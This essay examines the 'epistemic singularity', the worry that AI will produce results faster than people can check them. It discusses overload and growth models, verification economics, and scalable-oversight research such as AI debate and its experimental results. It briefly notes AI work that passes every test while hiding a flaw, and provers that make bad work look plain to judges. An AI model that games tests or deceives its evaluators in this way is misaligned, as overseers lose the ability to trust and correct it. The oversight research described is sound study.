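# Epistemic singularity: could AI produce knowledge faster than people can evaluate it?

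## What an epistemic singularity would be

An epistemic singularity is a possible point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) after which AI systems produce results faster than people can evaluate or understand them. These results may be mathematical proofs, scientific claims, research papers or computer programs. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge. "Singularity" comes from older speculation about machines that surpass human intelligence, where the main worry is what such machines would do. The narrower worry here is what happens to human knowledge when machines supply most new results and people can assess only a small share of them.

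The phrase "epistemic singularity" has no known founding text or settled definition, and the meaning of "singularity" is not much more settled. EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, a short reference entry, gives "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and rapidly becomes superhuman. Business leaders use the word more loosely. In February 2025, Elon Musk said humanity was on the singularity's "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Four months later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we had passed it, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts. In July 2026, Altman told a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a claim that Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) rejected. It is hard to see what observation would settle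 such a dispute.

According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), all careful accounts of a technological singularity occurring by mid-century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity (a turning point in human history) and superintelligence. An epistemic singularity would not require all three. Ten thousand AI systems, each no smarter than a competent graduate student, could produce more papers than the referees of every journal in a field could review.

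### Overload, opacity and pace

People who worry about machine-made knowledge have at least three problems in mind. One is overload, where each result might be easy enough for a competent person to assess, but there are too many results for the people and time available. Singh, in *Epistemic Destabilization*, calls this "epistemic inflation", an oversupply of claims relative to the capacity to verify them. More reviewers and better filters would help.

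Neither would do much about opacity, where a single result is too hard for any person to follow. According to Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity". Humphreys saw a parallel between early neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a calculation on many random inputs. Physicists used some of those simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice, so opacity alone does not make a result useless.

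Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* applies this idea to science done by AI, using chess as a comparison. The best chess engines often play in ways that no human fully understands, and people trust them because they plainly play better than any human. But a chess engine can be judged by its wins, whereas a theory in biology may have no comparable test for years. VandeHei (2026), in *Post-Comprehensible AI*, gives the condition another name and makes a slightly different complaint, that almost everyone now depends on a small circle of insiders. This dependence is a matter of degree, and relying on specialists one cannot assess (philosophers call this epistemic dependence) was common long before AI. A result that nobody can follow is a newer kind of problem than one that forty specialists can follow but the public and most scientists cannot.

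Even if people could assess and understand every result, they might not have time to act on it. Legislatures, courts and schools work on timetables of years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "compressed century", in which a hundred years of scientific, social and political advances arrive in a much shorter span, and *Beware epistemic collapse* uses their phrase "epistemic disruption" for what this would do to people's understanding of events. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) noted a milder acceleration. Radical ideas had once taken decades to spread through the culture, he wrote, and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that this might just be a writer's imagination failing with age.

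Much of the commentary does not distinguish overload from opacity. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese article about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports his announcement in September 2026 that the singularity has begun but is very unevenly distributed. The article warns of an "understanding deficit", in which answers are produced faster than they can be turned into human knowledge. That could mean there are too many answers or that the answers are too hard, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a journal can be overloaded with routine submissions that a second-year student could judge, and an unreadable proof is opaque even if it is the only new proof that year.

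### Checking, reviewing and understanding

"Evaluate" also covers several activities. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct. Reviewing it means judging whether it is sound, new and important enough to rely on or publish. Understanding it means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it and build on it.

Any of these can fail while the others succeed. A computer can check a million sums that nobody has done before, but no editor would publish any of them. Referees usually approve a laboratory study without repeating the experiment, so it can pass review with its central measurement unchecked. Someone can understand the idea of a proof well enough to lecture on it even though one of its steps is false.

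The most important combination for AI is checking without understanding. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI produces a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. The question is how comfortable people should be with taking it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome the drug, and they are surely right about the patient, who needs the treatment to work. But a researcher who wants to adapt it to a different tumour needs to know why it works, and the certificate may not help with that.

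Mathematics already has cases close to Tao's. Huxiu's article describes OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as 166 pages that nobody has fully understood. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Beisbart (2026) also separates the issues. He asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs and how AI can contribute to a better understanding of real-world systems, and answering yes to the first question would not settle the second.

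A field's capacity for evaluation therefore consists of separate capacities for checking, reviewing and understanding. A machine that multiplies the capacity for checking a thousandfold may leave the other two unchanged.

### Production, capacity and backlog

A small model makes the overload worry precise. The production rate, P, is the number of new results per year, and the evaluation capacity, E, is the number that people and institutions can properly assess per year. The backlog, B, is the number of results still awaiting evaluation. Each year it changes by P − E, except that it cannot fall below zero.

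Suppose output starts at 100 results a year and doubles every year, while the capacity to evaluate results starts at 120 a year and grows by 10% a year. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Year | New results | Capacity | Capacity as a share of that year's output | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 120% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 132 | 66% | 68 |
| 2 | 400 | 145 | 36% | 323 |
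| 3 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 963 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 176 | 11% | 2,387 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 193 | 6% | 5,394 |

The evaluators start with spare capacity and can assess more each year. By year five they can assess about 60% more than at the start, but only 6% of what is produced that year. If production then stopped, they would need about 28 years at that year's pace to clear the backlog.

The starting levels matter much less than the growth rates. In year t, evaluators can cover a share of output equal to 1.2 × 0.55^t, because their capacity grows by a factor of 1.1 each year and output by a factor of 2 (1.1/2 = 0.55). If they started with a hundred times the capacity, 12,000 instead of 120, they would keep up through year eight and fall behind in year nine. If capacity instead started at 120 but doubled every year, as output does, it would cover 120% of output indefinitely. Training does not double the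 number of human experts every year, so in practice this would mean having machines do much of the evaluation.

The model's obvious weakness is that it counts every result equally. A backlog of 5,000 may be harmless if 95% of new results are duplicates or trivia that nobody will use, but even one unchecked result is too many if it is a flawed design for a bridge that engineers are about to build. The model also applies separately to each field and activity. Production of new mathematics might overtake the capacity to understand it years before it overtakes the capacity to check it, and production of some kinds of software might never overtake the capacity to check them. A single date is therefore unlikely to mark the epistemic singularity for everything.

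### Explosive and exponential growth

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, for instance because it becomes infinite. Whether a growing quantity has such a point depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Let K be the stock of knowledge, and suppose that it grows as

dK/dt = a·K^(1+e)

Here dK/dt is the speed at which K grows, a is a positive constant, and e measures how far the feedback exceeds simple proportion. If e is zero, K grows exponentially, at a speed proportional to its current size. It then doubles at fixed intervals and is finite at every date. An exponential curve has no special point, because the place where it seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the axes.

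If e is above zero, growth is explosive, or "hyperbolic". Write K0 for the stock at the start. Dividing both sides by K^(1+e) and integrating gives

K^(−e) = K0^(−e) − e·a·t

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·a·K0^e). K^(−e) can approach zero only if K grows without limit, so the stock of knowledge becomes infinite at that date. For example, if K0 is 1 and a is 0.05 per year, K doubles about every 14 years under exponential growth. With e equal to 1, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 20. With a much weaker feedback, e equal to 0.1, K becomes infinite at year 200.

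No real quantity becomes infinite, so when an equation reaches infinity at some date, the sensible reading is that it stops describing the world some time before then. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that the discrete versions of such models, in which growth happens in steps, have no singularity and usually represent real systems better. It adds that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate the date of a singularity reliably. One earlier estimate put a singularity in the growth of GDP per capita at 2005, and the paper regards its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as essentially a coincidence.

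What might happen instead is the subject of Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*. Dolgonosov applies the e = 1 case to the production rate v, not to the stock, so that dv/dt = a·v² and the rate becomes infinite at 1/(a·v0), where v0 is the starting rate. The full model then adds a brake for scarce resources, energy above all, and a loss term for obsolete knowledge, noise and slow adoption:

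dv/dt = a·v²(1 − b·v) − c·v

The explosion now levels off. In one of Dolgonosov's scenarios, the rate settles at about 95% of the maximum that resources allow if it starts above roughly 5% of that maximum. If it starts lower, it declines to zero.

The loss term includes verification. Dolgonosov argues that AI can generate many hypotheses quickly, but humanity may need many years to find out which of them are safe to act on. Dolgonosov counts something as knowledge only after verification, so by this definition knowledge cannot be produced faster than it is evaluated, and the backlog of unverified hypotheses contains only candidates for knowledge.

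Evaluation can fall behind whether or not the production of knowledge grows explosively. The table above assumes only exponential growth. Under explosive growth, the production rate approaches infinity at a finite date, so any evaluation capacity that stays finite must fall behind before then. Even slow growth is enough. If production rises by ten results a year and capacity never rises, production will eventually exceed capacity. Conversely, a capacity that speeds up in step with production keeps pace even with explosive growth. The outcome depends on the gap between the two growth rates, so an epistemic singularity is better pictured as two curves crossing than as one curve shooting upwards. Showing that knowledge will not grow explosively therefore does not show that people can keep up with it.

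### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 memorial essay, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity. Ulam does not indicate that von Neumann meant the term technically, but the technical meaning suits an unpredictable future better than a curve going to infinity does. Ulam's essay also mentions an early complaint about overload that did not involve machines. In one of his last articles, von Neumann regretted that no one person could any longer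 have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

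Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 essay he compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". In his 1993 essay he expected the technical means within thirty years and described the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress speeding up, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He mentioned this lesser possibility in a parenthesis, but it is quite close to what people now mean by overload.

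Whether something is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. The SF Encyclopedia notes a suggestion that some version of the Singularity has already happened, because earlier generations could not have predicted today's networked, data-dense life. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) discusses the singularity from the outside and from the inside as separate topics. An epistemic singularity would similarly be a singularity for human evaluators, while the AI systems beyond it might find the results easy to follow.

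### Four views and what divides them

Some people expect production to outrun evaluation, because machines can make claims with little effort while experts still need a lot of time to judge them. Singh's "epistemic inflation" is one version of this view. Others expect checking to keep pace, because for some problems a solution is much easier to check than to find (a verification asymmetry), and machines can do both.

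Others accept that machines may check everything but deny that this is enough, a position stated in the title of Hullman's *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. On this view, a science full of certified answers that nobody understands has lost something it needs, even if the backlog of unchecked results is short. Finally, some doubt the premise of explosive growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis of rapidly self-improving machines rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is experiments, which intelligence alone cannot speed up indefinitely.

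These views are partly compatible, since a person could hold that proofs will always be checkable, that hardly anyone will understand them, and that medicine will advance only as fast as its trials. The remaining disagreements are mostly about a few questions. Can people trust machines to check machine-made results, or will the producer and the checker make the same mistakes? How many important questions can't be settled by machines because they depend on a slow experiment or a judgment of importance? Can people come to understand a result years after a machine finds it, or will some results never be understood? If AI begins to improve AI, could human evaluation still keep up?

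## The case that production will outrun evaluation

People who expect production to outrun evaluation use different vocabularies, but most of them share one argument:

1. AI makes plausible claims cheap to produce.
2. Evaluating a claim takes the attention of competent people, which is scarce.
3. The supply of that attention cannot grow as fast as production.
4. People and firms have reasons to use claims before anyone has evaluated them.
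5. So a growing share of the claims in use will never have been evaluated.

The argument depends on its fourth premise, which often goes unstated. The first three imply only a backlog, which does little harm if everybody ignores it.

### Cost as a filter

Producing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise, data and months of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) argues that this effort acted as a rough filter, and that peer review, citation and journal prestige all depended on it. AI makes papers easier to produce without making them comparably easier to verify. The literature then fills with what Ma calls "epistemic pollution", unreliable work that looks legitimate. Much of it is careless rather than fraudulent. On this account, the filters can fail even if authors and referees behave as well as before.

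Ma also points out that an author organises an argument once, whereas everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a paper takes six hours to verify and fifty people each do so, they spend 300 hours in total. Filtering remains sustainable only while the effort of verifying one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity.

AI may also remove some of the evaluation that people used to do in the course of producing knowledge. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, observes that someone who had spent months on a proof usually knew where it was weak and could answer referees' questions about it. An AI can now write a proof for someone who can neither follow it nor vouch for it, which makes the referee the first person to evaluate it.

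Terence Tao's toy model of this change, which Saunders reports, starts with a hard problem that takes six months to solve and another month to write up. Most people who spend six months solving it will spend the extra month writing. If AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing only to three weeks, then in Tao's invented figures, solutions rise from 100 to 5,000 and careful write-ups from 90 to 500. Careful write-ups increase more than fivefold but fall from 90% of the literature to 10%.

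Some evidence suggests that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports this gap at every stage, from finding ideas to publicising results. AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do when somebody carries them out, and AI-written code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. A reader who only skims the output would miss both problems.

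### Two racing costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) They think "human verification bandwidth" will limit growth once machines can do most of the work. Their model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task i is

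c_A(i) = i/K

where K stands for computing power together with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S

Here w is an expert's wage, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about an outcome emerges. The latency is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture-capital investment. S is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert judge an outcome before the truth emerges. Latency raises the cost even if the expert spends little time on the task, because somebody remains liable for undetected errors in the meantime.

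A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage w. It can afford to verify the result if c_H is below a verification budget B, the most that verification is worth for that task. These two thresholds give four zones:

| | Verification affordable | Verification unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

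An example with invented numbers illustrates how tasks move between zones. Let w and B equal 1, S equal 5, and the latency of task i equal 10i years, so that harder tasks take longer to judge. Experts can then afford to verify the easier half of all tasks. When K is 0.3, firms automate 30% of tasks and can verify all of those. When K reaches 0.8, they automate 80% but can still verify only 50%, which leaves 30% of all tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues call this difference the "measurability gap". More computing power widens it because K appears in the first formula but not the second.

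They expect S to shrink as well. People gain experience by doing routine work, and experience fades without practice:

dS/dt = T_m + T_sim − δ·S

T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. If the two kinds of practice total 0.5 and δ is 0.1 a year, S stays at 5. If firms automate junior jobs and practice falls to 0.4, S falls towards 4, getting halfway there in about seven years. The share of tasks that experts can verify eventually drops from 50% to 40%. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account, but the study measured employment and did not directly measure anyone's ability to verify.

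Senior experts face a "codifier's curse", in which their corrections become training data that helps automate similar tasks. An expert who refuses to sell their knowledge gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge will sell theirs.

The model also gives a reason for the fourth premise. A firm that uses unverified AI work keeps the savings, while much of the damage falls on others or appears only after the feedback latency has passed. Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of AI labour by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which AI systems depart from what people intended. If people verify half of all AI labour and a tenth of the rest departs from what they intended, 5% of all AI labour does hidden harm. One example of the externality in the paper is a program that passes every test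 but contains a security flaw deep in its dependencies.

### Drift and tired validators

In this model, human experts may be scarce, but their judgments are sound. Singh doubts that their judgments would stay sound under pressure. Singh describes two mechanisms besides the oversupply of claims: recursive drift and validator fatigue.

Recursive drift begins when AI output enters the material from which people and later AI systems learn. Developers may train a model directly on another model's output. More often, perhaps, people put AI-written claims into papers and posts, which developers later collect as training data. Singh expects the same phrases and citations to recur more often as their connection to evidence weakens. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case. An AI agent preparing a report on market sentiment picks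 up a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse. It reports the story as news, and other AI systems repeat it. Someone who then looks for independent confirmation will find many reports that all trace back to the same fictional story.

For validator fatigue, Singh proposes the ratio

F = L/(A·Q)

where L is the load of synthetic and recycled material, A is the attention available, and Q is how finely validators can tell good work from bad. If the load doubles while attention halves, F quadruples. Above some threshold, which differs between fields, validators stop tracing claims to their sources and judge by format, fluency and the number of citations. Singh mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York in which fabricated citations survived the initial checks. The case is famous, of course, because somebody did eventually look them up.

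Singh analyses no new data but specifies findings that would refute the model, such as no sustained gap between the growth of production and of validation capacity. For one of the proposed warning signs, Singh subtracts the speed at which production grows from the speed at which capacity grows, and treats a sustained negative result as a sign of trouble. This measure ignores the existing levels of production and capacity. In the table in the previous section, capacity grows by 12 in the first year and output by 100, which gives −88, even though the evaluators began that year with no backlog and spare capacity. A negative value may therefore come years before any real overload, especially in a field with a large reserve of reviewers.

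Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, go further and warn that critical peer review of AI agents by humans could become "obsolete". They present this as a threat that depends on people continuing to delegate and on the systems becoming highly competent. "Obsolete" could mean that human reviewers are too slow to matter or that they no longer catch anything that machines miss. The second would be much better for accuracy, but either could leave people completely dependent on AI experts in fields that humans can hardly follow, which is the outcome Marchal and colleagues fear. They want AI agents to provide an audit trail for their claims and to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold.

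### How the failures feed each other

These problems make each other worse. Overloaded reviewers approve more weak work, which then enters the literature and the training data. Later systems produce more work in the style reviewers approved, so the next reviewers have more to read and find it harder to tell good work from weak.

Incentives can have the same effect even if nobody is tired. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), inspection is worthwhile only if

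g·Δq ≥ c_v

roughly speaking, where g is the evaluator's ability to tell careful work from quick work, Δq is the difference in quality between them, and c_v is the cost of verification. Evaluators who fall below this threshold rationally stop inspecting, and everyone's reward then follows the average quality. Suppose careful work is worth 10 and costs 8 to produce, while quick AI work is worth 4. If 80% of the work is careful, the average reward is 8.8 and careful producers cover their costs. If the share falls to 60%, the reward is 7.6 and they start to leave. This lowers the average again, so more of them leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is also how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market.

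### The retreat to reputation

People who cannot assess a claim often assess its source instead. Saunders expects this wherever a machine cannot verify the claim. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) describes readers who use the author, institution, venue and citation count as substitutes for evidence. Polished writing also used to help readers judge a paper, but AI has made it easy to produce. Saunders cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it.

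A good track record is harder to fake than good prose, so a reader with two hundred new papers and one free afternoon should probably start with authors who have been right before. But correct results from newcomers may then wait years to be checked, and mistakes by established authors may go unnoticed. Relying on track records also depends on the evaluation it replaces. A mathematician's reputation is informative because other people once checked that mathematician's proofs line by line. If people stop checking, the reputation will last for a while after it has stopped being good evidence.

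Zong and Zhang suggest that evaluators should record their own judgment before they see anyone else's. In experiments from other domains, seeing other people's ratings changed participants' judgments, sometimes without making them more accurate.

### What the argument assumes

The premise that AI makes plausible claims easy to produce is well supported, but the premise that evaluation depends on scarce human attention is largely an assumption in the economic model. Because Catalini and colleagues define the cost of verification by wages, delays and human experience, it cannot fall as computing power grows, and so the gap between production and evaluation widens in their model.

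Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to verify AI, which could in principle close the gap between production and evaluation because its cost falls towards zero as computing power grows. They reject this solution because a producer and a checker built in the same way may have the same blind spots (correlated error). In their model, a penalty multiplies the drift away from human intentions whenever AI does the verifying. They assume this penalty is much greater than one but do not estimate it. I would want a measurement of it before putting much weight on the model's pessimistic conclusions about AI checkers.

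Zong and Zhang defend the second premise differently. They argue that even if AI becomes a much better verifier, people must be able to understand and contest the evidence, because people are responsible for the shared scientific record. This is a reason to keep humans involved, but it does not show that results verified only by machines are likely to be wrong.

Ma gives two arguments for the third premise, that evaluation cannot grow as fast as production. The first is that paper mills can use cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become, so better models will not stop the mills from producing bad papers in bulk. This seems right, although a cheap and reliable machine checker would catch many of those papers. The second is that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a verifier must still check them one at a time. I find this less convincing, since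 a thousand copies of a checker can read a thousand papers at once. Ma has stronger evidence from tests in which automated checkers missed many serious errors, but newer models may do better than the ones tested.

Ma's own proposal also suggests that the effort needed to evaluate a paper is not fixed. In ordinary prose, it is hard to see which evidence supports which claim, so Ma wants authors to publish "blueprints", graphs that link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. If these work, people and machines will be able to evaluate more papers in the same time.

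### Do most claims need evaluating?

The best objection is that most claims don't need evaluation, because nobody relies on them. Suppose a field's output rises from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000, but people rely on only 200 of them in either case. If evaluators can handle 300 a year, they can still evaluate all 200, even though the share of papers they can evaluate has fallen from 30% to 0.3%. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in their verification budget, since some tasks are not worth verifying.

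The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance which claims will matter. Finding the 200 papers among the 100,000 is already a kind of evaluation. At five minutes each, a first look takes about 83 hours for 1,000 papers and more than 8,300 hours for 100,000. The screening will also make mistakes. If it wrongly selects 2% of the papers that do not matter, evaluators with time for 300 papers will receive about 2,000 unnecessary ones. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI discovery, similarly finds no universal rule for dividing effort between generating candidates and verifying them. The best division depends on how well a ranking predicts which candidates are valid.

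*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives the most careful version of this reply, using a model of peer review. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor can observe only its scope. Scope helps the editor identify strong researchers as long as weaker ones find ambitious projects too hard to imitate. When research takes less effort to produce, the editor must demand broader projects to tell the two apart, and these take longer to review. Beyond some point, no finite amount of reviewer time would be enough. The editor then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, so the average quality of the work under review falls. As it falls, reviewers offer less of their time, because they volunteer in the expectation of contributing to science.

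Past a threshold, making work easier to produce therefore never increases reviewer time or verified knowledge, and sometimes reduces them, even if the editor always chooses the best policy. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce either and might increase both. The bottleneck in this model arises because the editor doesn't know which work deserves attention. Achim finds that better preliminary screening or easier verification would reduce this bottleneck, and that submission fees can also help.

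I think the reply only partly succeeds, because people can often wait to evaluate a claim until someone wants to use it. A lemma can go unchecked until another mathematician needs it, and that mathematician has a good reason to go through it. Waiting is much riskier when the first use can do serious harm, as with a new drug, or when automated systems build on a claim before any person notices.

As a compromise, Zong and Zhang would give priority to claims that are uncertain, consequential and neglected, to evaluators who are competent and independent, and to kinds of verification that add a lot of evidence for the resources they use. Somebody would still have to guess how consequential a claim will be, and they want pilot projects to test whether such rankings predict anything. If the rankings do, evaluation would have to keep pace only with the claims that people are about to rely on, including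 some whose importance the rankings had missed.

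## The case that checking can keep pace

People who expect checking to keep pace doubt the overload argument's assumption that evaluation depends on scarce human attention, because machines can do much of the checking and nobody has to check everything. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several AI models certify that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. Programmers already run automated tests on code written by AI, and mathematicians use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Cunningham expects other knowledge workers to adopt automated checks too as models get better at verification.

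### Easy to check, hard to find

To find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 3233, someone could try dividing it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until the sixteenth, 53, works. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 53 by 61. This gap is a verification asymmetry, and it widens quickly as the numbers grow. For a number with more than 600 digits, a computer can check two proposed factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. The security of the internet depends on this, as the post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. The post also argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable if its answers are far easier to verify than to generate. A program that proposed the wrong factors 99 times out of 100 would still be an excellent tool for factoring, since one multiplication exposes each wrong answer.

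NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) For example, 53 is a certificate for the question "Does 3233 have a factor between 2 and 60?" Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are far harder to answer than to check, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But a question's being in NP doesn't guarantee that a "no" can be checked quickly. There may be no quick way, for instance, to confirm a computer's report that no route through thirty cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres.

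In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Models learn by trial and error, so they need a score for each attempt. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a computer can score many attempts at once within seconds, and the scores track quality closely and rank the attempts. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all these conditions. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Writing a thorough set of tests for a program is tedious, but afterwards anyone can run them on a thousand candidate programs.

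If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check, which helps evaluators. But the law covers what AI learns to do well, and people also use AI for tasks it does badly. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test. A model could propose a thousand diets in a few hours even if nobody knew how to train it to propose good ones.

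### Easier is not the same as easy

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that most work resembles factoring. In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who in Wentworth's reading thinks verification is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, but the pain comes hours later, so they may not connect it to the screen. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not know to look for. He expects research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

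He also argues that the intuition from NP does not generalize, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values is not one of them, since nobody can write down the test the refrigerator would have to pass. Even a formal proof that one model was best would not help him, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

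Even in pure mathematics, checking is sometimes harder than doing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. The usual reply is that people do not have to accept arbitrary programs, because they can reject any that does not obviously stop and ask for a plainer one. This works well when the programmer is careless, but less well when the programmer makes bad work look plain.

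One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that Christiano claimed only that verification is easier than generation. Another pointed out that checking a chair's comfort by sitting in it is easier than building the chair. Wentworth answered that delegating AI safety work would be dangerous if even one essential property were hard to verify.

Checking does not keep pace just because it is easier than finding. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours to find a proof and ten to check one, so that one checker can keep up with ten finders. If a machine then finds a proof every hour, ten people must be checking at all times. A thousand such machines would require ten thousand people. Checking a proof is still easier for a person than finding one, but that helps only if checking speeds up too.

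### Judging work beyond one's own skill

A flaw that is hard to find may be easy to confirm once someone points to it. An accountant might spend weeks finding a false invoice that a juror can recognise in a minute. Much research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, tries to exploit this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it.

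Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more structured method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. For example, a novice cannot tell who is winning a game of Go, but if two expert programs play the game out, the novice only has to check that they follow the rules and count the score. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in NP with the help of one AI that supplies certificates. With two AIs in debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

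Such a debate need not take much of the judge's time, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, points to a single step that he considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If the computation has s elementary steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the cost of learning which step Bob means, and the other three bits are the two inputs and the output of that step. For a computation of about a million steps this comes to 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one more. Individual results could therefore become enormously longer without costing the judge much, though more results would still require more judgments. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge can settle each step just by looking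 at it.

Experiments with real judges have been less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on obscure scientific and technological subjects. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement, which was false in half of the runs, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate clearly worked better than listening to one persuasive adviser, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

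Debate gave mixed results when AI models weaker than the debaters replaced the human judges. When no beliefs were planted, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

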